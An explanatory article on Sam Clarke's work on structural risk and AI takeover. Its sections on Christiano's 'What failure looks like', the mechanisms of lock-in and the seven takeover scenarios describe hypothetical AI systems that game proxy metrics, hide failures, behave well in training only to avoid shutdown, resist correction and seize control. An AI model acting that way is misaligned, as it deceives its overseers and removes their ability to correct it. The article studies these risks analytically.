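# Sam Clarke on structural risk and the sources of existential risk from AI

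## Accidents, misuse and structure: the idea Clarke started from

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI causes, or helps cause, human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Writing on the subject has mostly concerned AI systems that act against their makers' wishes and people who use AI to do deliberate harm. Between 2020 and 2022 the researcher Sam Clarke wrote a series of forum posts and papers, many of them with co-authors, on other routes to catastrophe and how they relate to each other. One idea behind that work comes from the political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, who argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that AI can do great harm even when every system works as intended and nobody misuses it.

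### Clarke and his writings

Clarke has a background in computer science and philosophy. He was a summer research fellow at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2020, and by 2022 he was working at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. He later became Strategy Manager at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford, according to an undated profile from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). GovAI's *Team* page did not list him in November 2026.

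His pieces on the sources of risk are, in order:

- September 2020: *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (2020), on how a scenario from a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano could become permanent
- June 2021: *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, with Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett, on which scenarios 75 researchers thought most likely
- September 2021: *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (2021), with Sammy Martin, a comparison of stories in which AI systems take control
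- January 2022: *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, with Jess Whittlestone, which treats structure as a way of looking at any risk
- July 2022: *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022), also with Whittlestone, on effects that could last for many generations
- August 2022: *Classifying sources of AI x-risk*, a tree of the sources of existential risk

Most of these are short, and Clarke presented several as tentative. He called the 2020 post his best guess after about 70 hours of work and conversations with around ten people, and he introduced the tree as a "quick attempt".

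### The basic terms

An existential risk can come from nature or from people. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) gives a supervolcanic eruption and a nuclear conflict as examples. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would also count, even without extinction, because humanity would have lost most of its potential.

An existential risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being the catastrophe itself. *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* uses conflict as an example. A war erodes trust and cooperation between countries, which leaves them less able to deal with another threat, such as a pandemic. If the war itself kills everyone or causes a collapse from which nobody can recover, Clarke counts it as the catastrophe rather than a risk factor.

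Accident risk comes from AI systems behaving in ways nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. Misuse risk comes from people using AI for harmful purposes, as when a fraudster sends out fake audio of a real person's voice. The two call for different remedies. Researchers try to prevent accidents by making systems easier to inspect and less likely to fail badly in new circumstances. To limit misuse, they have discussed reviewing AI research before publication and keeping dangerous tools from people likely to misuse them.

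In a collective action problem, each actor gains by doing what leaves all of them worse off. Clarke gives the example of electricity companies. Each one does better in the short term by burning fossil fuels, and competitors would drive any company that stopped out of business, but the burning changes the climate for everyone. No company is malicious and no power station has malfunctioned, so the harm is neither misuse nor an accident in the senses just given.

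### The argument of Zwetsloot and Dafoe

In February 2019, when the article appeared on the legal and security website Lawfare, Zwetsloot was a doctoral student at Yale and Dafoe directed GovAI, then part of the Future of Humanity Institute. Sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse was by then a prevailing approach, and it remains influential. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which include effects on labour markets and human autonomy. The third group covers some of what Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought was missing in 2019, but as a further class of harms, whereas they proposed a set of questions to ask about every class.

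Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that the accident and misuse views tend to focus only on the last link in a causal chain, which is the system that misbehaved or the person who abused it. Policy then concentrates on that link too, through ethical guidelines for engineers and users, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for the guilty. They argue that the chain is often much longer, and that its earlier links, including the effect of technology on the situation in which people make their choices, offer further places to intervene.

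Their example is the role of railways in the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, the European powers depended on railways to mobilise their armies, and the schedules interlocked, so a government had to decide quickly and mobilise fully or not at all. Governments that were acting largely in defence, and were unsure of each other's plans, had little room to wait. The war therefore broke out sooner and spread further than it otherwise might have, even though nobody misused the trains and they did not break down.

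Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians and political scientists still dispute how much the railways mattered. The example can illustrate how a technology could work in this way despite the dispute, but it is poor evidence of how large such effects are.

To prevent harm, someone worried about misuse would change a malicious individual's motives or deny them access to the technology, and someone worried about accidents would want a more patient, competent or cautious engineer. In both cases, changing one agent's behaviour would greatly reduce the chance of harm. The structural perspective assumes that in many situations the risk would stay about the same even if that agent held back. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this with an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke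 and Whittlestone explain that this is because many people might set off the avalanche, and anyone who hopes to prevent it by controlling people has to stop all of them.

Suppose twenty hikers cross a slope, and each independently has a 10% chance of starting an avalanche. The chance that at least one starts an avalanche is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If one hiker stays at home, it falls only to 1 − 0.9¹⁹, or about 86%. If all twenty cross a gentler slope, where each has a 1% chance, it falls to about 18%. How closely a real case resembles this one depends on how many actors could cause the harm and whether another would step in if one withdrew. The structural perspective is therefore more useful for some risks than for others, and its opening assumption needs checking in each case.

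Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest finding where structure matters by asking whether a technology makes defensive moves hard to tell from aggressive ones, whether it spreads easily to people who could abuse it, and whether it adds to uncertainty and misunderstanding. They also ask whether it creates trade-offs between private gain and public harm, or between safety and performance, and whether it makes competition look like a race that only one side can win. Existing incentives can affect how people build and use AI, and AI can also change people's incentives.

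### From AI to structure: nuclear deterrence

Nuclear strategy is the clearest example of AI altering incentives. Deterrence depends on secure second-strike forces, meaning weapons that would survive a surprise attack and could then be used to retaliate. As long as both sides have them, neither can expect to gain by attacking first.

AI could undermine this balance by improving how states collect and process data. A state might then track its rival's missiles, submarines and command systems much more closely, perhaps closely enough to destroy them in a single attack. The rival, aware of this, could no longer rely on its ability to retaliate. In a crisis it would be under pressure to escalate before it lost its forces, even if its aims were purely defensive. AI would have made war more likely, even if it played no part in the fighting.

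The usual remedies for accidents and misuse do not solve this problem. Making the tracking software more reliable would give the rival more reason to be afraid. A state could promise not to use such software, but its rival would have little reason to believe the promise without a way to check it.

It is uncertain how likely any of this is, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe presented the scenario as an illustration that deserved attention, not as a forecast. Clarke and Whittlestone's 2022 survey of the literature included this mechanism and others. Cyberattacks might knock out an opponent's nuclear command and control. AI might make it harder to tell where an attack came from, which would make attacking less risky. Countries with military AI systems that are powerful but easy to destroy might be tempted to use them before losing them. These arguments about incentives help explain how a war could start,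 but they are less useful for estimating how often that would happen.

The same pattern appears outside the military. If AI gives large firms a growing advantage over small ones, markets may drift towards monopoly. If it makes machines better value than workers, employers will replace workers, and if it makes personal data easier to collect and sell, people will have less privacy. Zwetsloot and Dafoe count these as structural effects because the harm can occur without an accident or obvious misuse.

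### From structure to AI: the Uber crash

For influence in the other direction, Zwetsloot and Dafoe turn to a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. (*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* mistakenly refers to the death of a passenger. The operator in the driver's seat was unhurt.)

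Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, in line with the accident view. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, investigators then learned that the car had detected Herzberg early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had deliberately turned the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make their car look bad compared with competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering whether to cut the self-driving unit. Better engineers might have helped, but market and internal company pressures had also raised the risk.

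The US National Transportation Safety Board's crash report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), came out nine months after the article and complicates this account. It found that the driving system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Fortune (2019) reported that the system first classified her as a vehicle and then changed its classification several times, and that its designers had not planned for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The early commentators were therefore partly right about the technology. Uber told investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

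The braking story is also less simple than the 2019 article suggests. The NTSB found that when Uber switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking, it removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it. Uber's own system would not brake hard once a crash had become unavoidable, and relied on the operator to step in. Streetsblog USA reported that Uber officials said they had disabled Volvo's automatic braking because it was not compatible with their driving system. In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB mentions neither competitors nor the new chief executive.

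That statement puts the operator first. She had been looking at her phone, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or lessen its force. The crash is therefore an awkward example of a structural cause if the test is strictly whether a change in one person's behaviour would have mattered. But the investigators also described long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber had no adequate measures against it and, according to Streetsblog USA, had reduced the number of test drivers in each car from two to one five months earlier. Another operator might well have looked up that night, but across a whole fleet and many months of testing, somebody was likely to be looking away at the wrong moment.

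The investigators listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing among the contributing factors. Both would have made a crash more likely whoever sat in the driver's seat, and they are better evidence for the structural reading than the engineers' disputed motives.

### What would have to change

If incentives push many actors towards the same risky choice, a remedy has to change the behaviour of many of them at once. Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that AI policy needs shared norms and institutions as well as better engineering. They also want the discussion to include social scientists and historians, who often study wars, segregation and other outcomes that can arise without anyone intending them.

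Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can already set rules and liabilities that bind every company, so that being careful does not put a company at a competitive disadvantage. After the Tempe crash, for example, the NTSB asked the federal road safety regulator to require a safety self-assessment from everyone testing automated cars on public roads. It also asked Arizona to make developers apply before testing and include a plan for managing inattentive operators. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the main obstacle at the national level is that regulators lack resources and competence.

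The difficulty is greater between states because no legitimate authority can impose a common rule on them. For example, Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, knew that autonomous weapons carry a serious risk of accidents, but he expected the United States to build them if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from fighting at machine speed. A government in that position may accept a risk it would rather avoid, and it will not want a safer design if that design is also slower.

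An agreement to escape this trap would need a shared definition of the problem, consensus on where to draw the lines, the technical means to monitor compliance, and the political means to punish violations. Zwetsloot and Dafoe take some hope from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. They add that such cooperation may hold only "for a while". The Montreal Protocol is still in force, but the United States left the missile treaty in 2002.

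## 2020 and 2021: how competition could hand control to AI for good

A month after Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article, Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) described how ordinary competition might gradually hand control of the future to AI systems. In September 2020, Clarke asked why people could not simply take that control back.

### Getting what you measure

Christiano thinks AI failure will probably not look like the stereotyped catastrophe, in which a powerful, malicious system surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone else. He describes his alternative in two parts.

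Part 1 starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are hard to measure. A campaign trying to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can test many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Machine learning tries huge numbers of strategies and keeps whatever scores well, so it advances easily measured goals more than others.

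Institutions would therefore train AI systems on proxy goals, which are easily measured substitutes for what people want. For example, they might use reported crime as a proxy for crime, or wealth on paper as a proxy for real control over resources. At first the proxy and the real goal would improve together, but with enough optimization the proxy would keep improving while the real goal did not. An AI system running law enforcement might end up hiding police failures and suppressing complaints. For a while people would notice such problems and correct the proxies. Eventually the corrections would become too complicated for human reasoning, and people would hand that job to AI systems too, leaving human values as one of many influences on the future.

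In part 2, some AI systems come to seek influence for themselves. They behave well as long as that helps them, then fail together during a war, cyberattack or other crisis, and people cannot recover.

Clarke concentrated on part 1, which he found more confusing. It does not describe AI systems directly killing everyone, so it is an existential catastrophe in its own right only if it leads to lock-in, where a bad state of the world becomes permanent or nearly so. People often reverse bad policies, and the 2019 essay does not make clear why they could not reverse this outcome too.

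### Five mechanisms of lock-in

Clarke proposes five mechanisms and illustrates them with policing, Facebook, capitalism and electricity. An imaginary city whose police rely on an AI system trained to minimise reported crime can illustrate all five.

**Short-term incentives and collective action.** The AI system is cheaper than extra staff, and the crime figures improve. Suppose the police chief discovers that they are improving partly because residents now find it harder to report crimes. If the chief drops the system, reported crime will rise in this city while it keeps falling elsewhere, and the chief may lose the job. Chiefs in other cities face the same choice. Something similar happened without AI when US police departments began using CompStat to track crime and inform decisions about promotion, which led to widespread underreporting. According to a podcast that Clarke cites, New York's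 reported crime was down 80% one year, but officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%.

In regulatory capture, the company that sells the system profits from it and lobbies against any regulator who tries to restrict it. Clarke's real example is Facebook, which spent $17 million lobbying the US government as regulators sought new rules in 2019.

Residents may really be safer and richer for a time, so it can be unclear whether the system is doing harm. Its defenders can point to statistics, while its critics may have only a vague sense that life is not as good as it could be. As long as people disagree about whether there is a problem, they will struggle to act on it together.

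**Dependency and deskilling.** After some years the city has closed its police academy, and few people know how to run an investigation. Switching the system off would leave the city with almost no police. Clarke expects that if research suggested that using electricity would make the distant future worse, people would modify the grid and try to discredit the research, but would not give up electricity.

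**Opposition to taking back influence.** Switching the system off would make reported crime rise, so a system that pursues low reported crime has a reason to prevent it. Its options depend on how general its abilities are. A narrow system that minimises complaints by the end of each day might offer better protection to people who do not complain, but it would not plan a long advertising campaign against complaining. A more general system might divide its opponents, undermine their leaders or cut funding for research into better AI.

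Incentives, lobbying and ambiguity could delay a remedy for years, but a scandal, an election or better evidence might overcome them. The delay matters mainly because people lose their old skills in the meantime and the AI systems become more capable. By then people depend on the systems, which makes a remedy very disruptive, and opposition could defeat it.

Clarke first presents dependency and opposition together as the explanation of permanent lock-in. But when he discusses opposition, he treats dependency as something else that would make reversal slower and harder, since a society that finally recognised its mistake might accept disruption and expensive retraining. Opposition therefore has to explain most of why the lock-in would be permanent. Christiano combined the two in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). He said that once people have delegated their work to something like 100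 billion AI workers, they have no other options, and the AI workers can stop them from reversing the change.

Rohin Shah, who summarised Clarke's post for the *Alignment Newsletter*, also thought that dependency and opposition captured his own reasons for expecting lock-in, and that the other mechanisms were relevant but less important. He was less convinced that AI would make manipulated figures harder to detect. Clarke had argued that people who manipulate figures risk exposure, as eventually happened with CompStat, because outsiders can understand most human institutions to some extent, whereas AI systems are hard to interpret. Shah replied that AI systems are much more interpretable than human beings, so replacing individual employees with AI should make little difference. He thought a single system that replaced a whole institution probably would be harder to understand, but that by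 then it would be too late to prevent the failure.

Clarke conceded that part 1 was closer to the replacement of individuals. He added that the best way to organise AI workers may look nothing like a human institution, and that competition could push towards a less interpretable arrangement. Shah agreed, and said his own argument was not particularly strong. Another commenter pointed out that it is harder to find out why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a post than to ask a newspaper editor why an article is on the front page.

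### New Zealand as a precedent

Clarke looked for historical cases of the same mechanisms. Incentives, lobbying and ambiguity delayed action on climate change until some damage was irreversible, although that damage lasts for physical reasons. Farming arguably made life worse on average for thousands of years, but farming communities outnumbered and displaced foragers, and could not easily return to hunting and gathering.

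He considers the colonisation of New Zealand a fairly close analogy to part 1. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there. By 1872 the British, whose values were different, had substantial influence over the country's future.

According to Clarke, the British traded goods such as guns and metal tools for land. Each tribe had good reason to trade, because tribes without guns suffered devastating losses in the Musket Wars. But together the tribes were giving up the land their influence depended on. In 1848 the British bought more than 30% of New Zealand for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. The land allowed more settlers to come and dominate an agricultural economy.

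The Māori also could not easily tell at the time that this was a bad bargain. Most early contact was peaceful, and trade initially made them better off in absolute terms. About 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing it would bring more settlers. Once the British had established themselves, they broke agreements about how they would use the land, confiscated more of it under the New Zealand Settlements Act of 1863, and fought the New Zealand Wars.

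The case shows how a series of individually sensible bargains can leave a people with little control over its future. It is weaker evidence that competition alone makes such a loss permanent. The British had their own aims from the start, and they used law and armed force to keep their gains. The parallel supports permanence only if an AI system would resist giving back control in a comparable way. Even 150 years is short compared with the permanence that an existential catastrophe requires.

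Clarke calls his precedents "far from decisive" and says he could completely change his mind with more evidence about how quickly AI will advance and how general it will be. He also chose cases where the mechanisms had operated, and suggests that future work look for cases where they had not. The Montreal Protocol is a candidate, since governments acted before the damage became uncontrollable.

He nevertheless suspects that the mechanisms would be stronger with AI. Misinformation and isolated online communities could deepen the ambiguity, and for the first time the economy could run without most people's work. He is less sure about the effect of speed, because faster change makes people more likely to notice a problem but gives them less time to fix it.

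### Does AI have to seek power?

In a comment on a 2021 overview of AI threats, one reader argued that none of the five mechanisms could plausibly turn misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from what people want) into an existential catastrophe unless the AI also sought power. The reader saw no reason for competitive pressure or ambiguity to grow much worse over hundreds of years. In the reader's view, regulatory capture is a problem with the people who control AI, and making AI do what its developers intend would not solve it. The reader also thought that opposition clearly requires AI systems that resist human control.

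The commenter argued that depending on AI is no lasting problem if people can still find and correct its faults. Even if social media would be very hard to ban, the commenter considered that the wrong comparison, because companies can change it while people go on using it. YouTube's recommendation system, for instance, at first maximised clicks, and the company later modified it to learn from human feedback. Another participant agreed that power-seeking by misaligned AI was the main route to lock-in.

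Clarke later moved closer to this view by correcting a common reading of part 1. Many people, including Clarke and the researcher Richard Ngo, had thought it described AI systems that were narrow or not agentic (that is, they did not make plans to pursue their own goals). Clarke now wrote that the systems in part 1 are as general and agentic as those in part 2, and that they take control of humanity's future in both parts. This reading makes opposition easier to explain, but it also makes part 1 less distinct from the familiar fear of AI seizing power.

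Christiano's own comments under his 2019 essay support this. The researcher Carl Shulman complained that the essay was leaving readers with the impression that AI never takes over by force. Christiano replied that he did expect a takeover by robots soon after the events of part 1, perhaps within about a year, and that the essay was misleading about how long the gradual phase would last. He had focused on that phase because it was the last time people could still change the outcome.

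Shulman thought a halfway state would be unstable. People with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to improve alignment and undo most of the harm, while people who had lost that ability would go on to lose nearly everything. His view bears on how bad the outcome would be, which Clarke had left open in 2020. The locked-in worlds Clarke listed ranged from human extinction to a life much better than today's, in which humanity merely fails to use most of the universe's resources.

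### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that humanity could permanently lose control without any coordinated attempt by AI systems to take it. They start with two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well today. First, people steer these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. Second, the systems depend on human work and thought, which creates an incentive to keep people alive, productive and fairly content. In the United States, payments for labour equal about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending equals about 70%.

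If AI does most of the work better and more cheaply, employers who insist on human staff will lose to those who don't. Most income then no longer goes to workers, and people have less to spend on what they want. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to give its citizens a say. In the policing example, a city would no longer need its residents as taxpayers or police officers, and residents would find it harder to make the authorities fix a system that ignored their complaints.

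People might try to use the state to protect their place in the economy, but companies that gain from automation would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and so become richer still. Past regimes that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed because they depended on people. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI would remove this limit.

They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose their share of economic influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they cannot afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

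The 2021 commenter could not see why competitive pressure would become harder to resist over time. This gives a reason, because people lose bargaining power as their work becomes less necessary. Somebody still has to block reform, but it could be a company or a government using obedient AI. Kulveit and colleagues therefore say that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough. If they are right, the commenter's objection shows that alignment research alone cannot prevent this kind of lock-in, but it does not rule the lock-in out. Clarke gave such outcomes their own place in his 2022 tree, calling them value erosion.

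Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument includes only feedback loops that make matters worse. Historically, people have organised against technologies, reinterpreted them and fought over them, and Jedlička expects major social conflict over AI, possibly before the most advanced systems arrive. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and explain why they might fail. But they treat resistance mainly as something that competition weakens, and Jedlička is right that resistance could also change the course of events.

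A more optimistic essay, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that aligned AI could give people more effective control than they have through today's often selfish and incompetent leaders. It also suggests postponing most work on the problem, because a gradual danger becomes easier to understand as it develops and people could use powerful AI to respond. This only works if people recognise the danger while they can still act. Ambiguous signs could delay that recognition, and by then people might depend on AI so much that responding would be too disruptive.

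In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), permanent disempowerment requires that people lose meaningful influence and permanently lack any realistic means of restoring it. Dependence on AI does not necessarily cause either. *Gradual Disempowerment* makes a stronger case that people could lose influence than that they could never regain it, so the question Clarke raised in 2020 remains partly open.

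### Seven stories of AI takeover

By 2021 writers had described so many catastrophic scenarios of this sort that it was hard to tell which assumptions each one relied on. Clarke and Martin compared seven prominent stories of AI takeover, which they define as AI systems with goals undesirable by human standards making the most consequential decisions about the future. Three questions are enough to tell the stories apart: whether AI capabilities jump suddenly or grow steadily, whether one system takes control (unipolar) or many do (multipolar), and how the systems came to have the wrong goals.

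Clarke and Martin give two answers to the question about goals. With outer misalignment, the training objective rewards the wrong thing, for example if developers train a police system to reduce reported crime. With inner misalignment, the system acquires a different goal from the one it was trained on. It might learn to avoid being shut down, and behave well in training only because that keeps it running.

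| Scenario | What happens | Speed | Systems in control | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | One system quickly surpasses people at every task, in a world much like today's | Fast | One | Outer or inner |
| Flash economy | Several systems do so within months and divide the Earth between them | Fast | Many | Outer |
| What failure looks like, part 1 | Proxy goals gradually outweigh human ones | Slow | Many | Outer |
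| Another (outer) alignment failure story | Systems learn to make the world look good by controlling sensors | Slow | Many | Outer |
| Production Web | Systems maximise output and use up what people need to live | Slow | Many | Outer |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | Influence-seeking systems take over during a crisis | Slow | Many | Inner |
| Soft takeoff | One system pulls ahead of its rivals and defeats them | Slow | One | Outer or inner |

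Humanity fails to respond for very different reasons in the brain in a box scenario and in the Production Web, a scenario by the AI researcher Andrew Critch. In the first, the AI improves so fast that nobody has time to correct it. Competition may have led its developers to neglect safety, but the scenario doesn't depend on any later mistakes. The AI must, however, be able to overpower the whole world from a weak starting position.

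In the Production Web, companies deploy systems trained to maximise output or a similarly crude measure. The systems already run much of the economy when they turn against human interests, so they need less extraordinary abilities to prevail. Eventually they use up drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which people need but machines don't. This takes years, so the scenario needs an explanation for why people keep deploying the systems while the damage is visible.

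How much a slow story has to explain depends on how badly developers have specified the goal. Clarke and Martin compare a training objective to a window through which the AI system sees the world. A wide window, made up of human feedback and many different measurements, shows most of the harms people care about, and those harms count against the system. The system has to keep the world looking good, so there are few obvious disasters. In part 1 of Christiano's story, the window is wide enough that Clarke and Martin put the chance of AI leaving some people alone at perhaps 50%.

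If output is the only measure, poisoning a river doesn't count against the system. Accidents are therefore more frequent and more severe, and people see many more warning shots (small or medium-sized disasters caused by misaligned AI). The point of no return also comes sooner, because the systems only have to stop people from regaining control, not deceive them about the state of the world. Clarke and Martin think extinction is the only likely outcome.

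But people who have seen a series of disasters have strong reasons to stop deploying the systems. The Production Web can end in catastrophe only if competitive pressure is strong enough to keep companies and governments deploying them anyway. A cruder goal makes the ending worse, but it also means the story requires stronger competitive pressure.

Warning shots might still be rare even if a system's goal were crude. A system that could foresee being shut down after an accident might avoid accidents until people could no longer stop it. Quick fixes could also suppress small failures without solving the underlying problem, which would remain in more powerful systems. And the disasters themselves might damage public trust and institutions so much that people would be less able to respond to the next one.

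## Early 2022: structure as a way of looking at any risk

Competition drives events in the slow takeover stories, but the AI systems also have goals that nobody wanted, so it is not obvious what kind of risk the stories describe. By early 2022, forum writers were using the phrase "structural risk" for several different ideas. Clarke and Jess Whittlestone tried to clarify the term in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a short post that draws heavily on a talk by Zwetsloot.

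### A perspective before a category

Clarke and Whittlestone's main claim is that structure is first of all a way of looking at risk. This means asking how incentives make even competent, well-meaning people more likely to do something harmful. The question applies to any risk, including a car crash or a crime. Clarke and Whittlestone compare the idea to Andrew Critch's "robust agent-agnostic process", which tends to reach the same result whichever people or companies carry it out.

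They had been confused about where structural risk began and ended. For example, AI developers may have incentives to skimp on safety mechanisms, and it was unclear whether the resulting failures should count as accidents or structural risks. They became less confused once they stopped looking for a boundary.

This matters for claims about amounts, but not much to someone who only wants to point out that technology can do harm without malice or incompetence. If structure is a perspective, every risk can have structural causes, so it makes no sense to ask what share of existential risk from AI is structural, or how much priority to give to reducing "structural risk". One can still ask how important those causes are for a particular risk, or how far better incentives would reduce it compared with other measures.

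Suppose the chance of some AI disaster is 10%, and that relieving the competitive pressure on developers would cut it to 3%, while better engineering under the same pressure would cut it to 4%. These reductions, of seven and six percentage points, add up to more than the whole risk because some of the possible disasters require both haste and a technical error, so either remedy would prevent them. Someone choosing between remedies needs to know that relieving the pressure would cut the risk by an estimated 70%, but this doesn't mean that the disaster is 70% structural, with only 30% left for everything else.

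Clarke and Whittlestone still think people can treat structural risks as a category, defined as risks in which structural causes are especially important. People who do so should make the definition clear and accept that its boundaries will be vague.

### Two overlapping groups

They also describe two groups of risks that the structural perspective highlights, which match the two directions of influence in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 article. "AI risks with structural causes" match structure's effects on AI. "'Non-AI' risks partly caused by AI" match AI's effect on structure, where AI changes the incentives behind some other harm.

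Both groups overlap with accident and misuse risks, as the post's eight examples show.

| Example | Group | Malice or incompetence |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers trade safety for performance, as in the Uber crash | AI risk with structural causes | Some incompetence |
| Researchers spread models that others misuse, because of reputational incentives or publication requirements | AI risk with structural causes | Malice |
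| Competition gradually hands control to AI systems | AI risk with structural causes | Neither needed |
| Cheap misinformation erodes trust and hampers responses to crises | Non-AI risk partly caused by AI | Malice |
| AI speeds up dangerous science, such as some biotechnology, and bad actors obtain the results | Non-AI risk partly caused by AI | Malice |
| Better tracking makes nuclear forces vulnerable to a first strike | Non-AI risk partly caused by AI | Neither needed |
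| Surveillance systems become more worthwhile to build, and privacy erodes | Non-AI risk partly caused by AI | Neither needed |
| Large companies gain more from their size, and markets become more monopolistic | Non-AI risk partly caused by AI | Neither needed |

Clarke and Whittlestone write that the last three examples do not overlap with "misuse and structural risks". They evidently meant misuse and accident risks, since they chose all three for their structural causes.

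Even these three can involve malice. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had already pointed out that crisis escalation and the erosion of privacy might be malicious, for example when a government builds a surveillance system to crush its opponents.

Misinformation appears in both groups. Research incentives help spread language models, which make misinformation cheaper and so give propagandists more reason to produce it. Because these steps form a single causal chain, the two groups are better understood as directions of influence than as separate kinds of disaster.

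The gradual takeover is the hardest example to classify. The post defines an accident as unintended behaviour, and a takeover by systems with unwanted goals fits that definition. But Clarke and Whittlestone sort their examples by whether anyone was malicious or incompetent, and so conclude that the takeover is neither misuse nor an accident. Even on that test, a company that kept deploying such systems after a series of warning shots would not be acting very competently. Much of the later argument about the post depended on the difference between these two meanings of "accident".

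### Krueger's objection

The AI researcher David Krueger liked the distinction between the two groups and hoped people would adopt it widely. But in a comment on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, he complained that the post still accepted too much of the division between accidents and misuse.

Clarke and Whittlestone had written that the Uber crash could be "well-described" as an accident risk, although they also listed its structural causes. Krueger objected, finding it hard to believe that engineers could disable an emergency brake without realising that this would probably make the car less safe. Krueger thought they had put looking good ahead of safety, perhaps telling themselves that it would make little difference or that they had to do it to protect their livelihoods. The engineers' motives remain disputed, but Krueger's objection applies to anyone who knowingly takes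 such a risk.

In January 2023, Krueger developed the objection in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, arguing that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. Krueger expects companies to deploy AI recklessly, without properly accounting for the harm to others, and thinks this happens by default with any technology that has large potential side effects, unless regulation prevents it.

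Krueger argues that calling the outcome an accident makes an obvious danger sound unpredictable and absolves the people who ignored it. Calling it misuse suggests that someone set out to destroy the world, which, in Krueger's view, almost nobody wants, though most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of catastrophe in return for a large personal benefit. Krueger adds that even the stories of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI takeover, are full of developers racing each other and teams talking themselves into cutting corners. Krueger later clarified that the main problem was treating the two words as a dichotomy, rather than either word itself.

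Krueger preferred a scale of culpability from law:

- Intent: the person wants the harm, which roughly corresponds to misuse
- Oblique intent: the person knows the harm will be a side effect
- Recklessness: the person knows there is a chance of it
- Negligence: the person should have known there was a chance of it
- Accident: nobody could have expected the person to know

A developer who releases a system while believing it has a 5% chance of causing a disaster is reckless on this scale, even if the usual division between accidents and misuse would class the disaster as an accident. The scale is more precise than that division, but it measures what a particular person knew and wanted. An analyst could use it to show that ten rival developers were all reckless, but not to explain why they all made the same choice or to judge whether an eleventh would have made it too. The scale is therefore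 a better replacement for the division between accidents and misuse than for the structural perspective.

One commenter on Krueger's post worried that machine learning researchers who hear about "recklessness risk" might conclude that the warning is not about them, because they don't feel reckless at work. The commenter also feared that arguments about developers' psychology would distract from the properties of the AI itself.

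Krueger recommends Clarke and Whittlestone's post as a good primer on structural risk, yet "the large majority" is the sort of proportion they warn against. The claim might hold under their looser definition, in which structural causes are especially important, but Krueger doesn't say how important they would have to be. It is easier to assess as the causal claim that, in most plausible routes to catastrophe, competition and self-interest make the crucial bad decisions much more likely. The remark about Yudkowsky's stories supports this version. To show how much of the risk better incentives would remove, Krueger would also need to estimate how often careful developers under no pressure would still fail, which Krueger doesn't attempt.

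The comparison with climate change fits some routes better than others. Warming builds up from the emissions of many companies, and the gradual loss of control that Christiano described would build up from the actions of many companies too. A sudden takeover is closer to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's avalanche, since one developer's system could be enough to cause it.

### Does "structural" excuse everyone?

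Rohin Shah, who had earlier discussed lock-in with Clarke, thought Krueger had the connotations the wrong way round. People often call a product failure an "accident" and still blame someone for it, as they blame Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes. Shah thought "structural" was the term that suggested no particular person or organisation had been in the wrong.

Krueger granted that this was a good point and a possible rhetorical reason to avoid the word "structural", but still thought it often described reality better. If people think of a disaster as an accident, they may conclude that developers simply need to be more careful, and overlook the incentives that push developers to be less careful.

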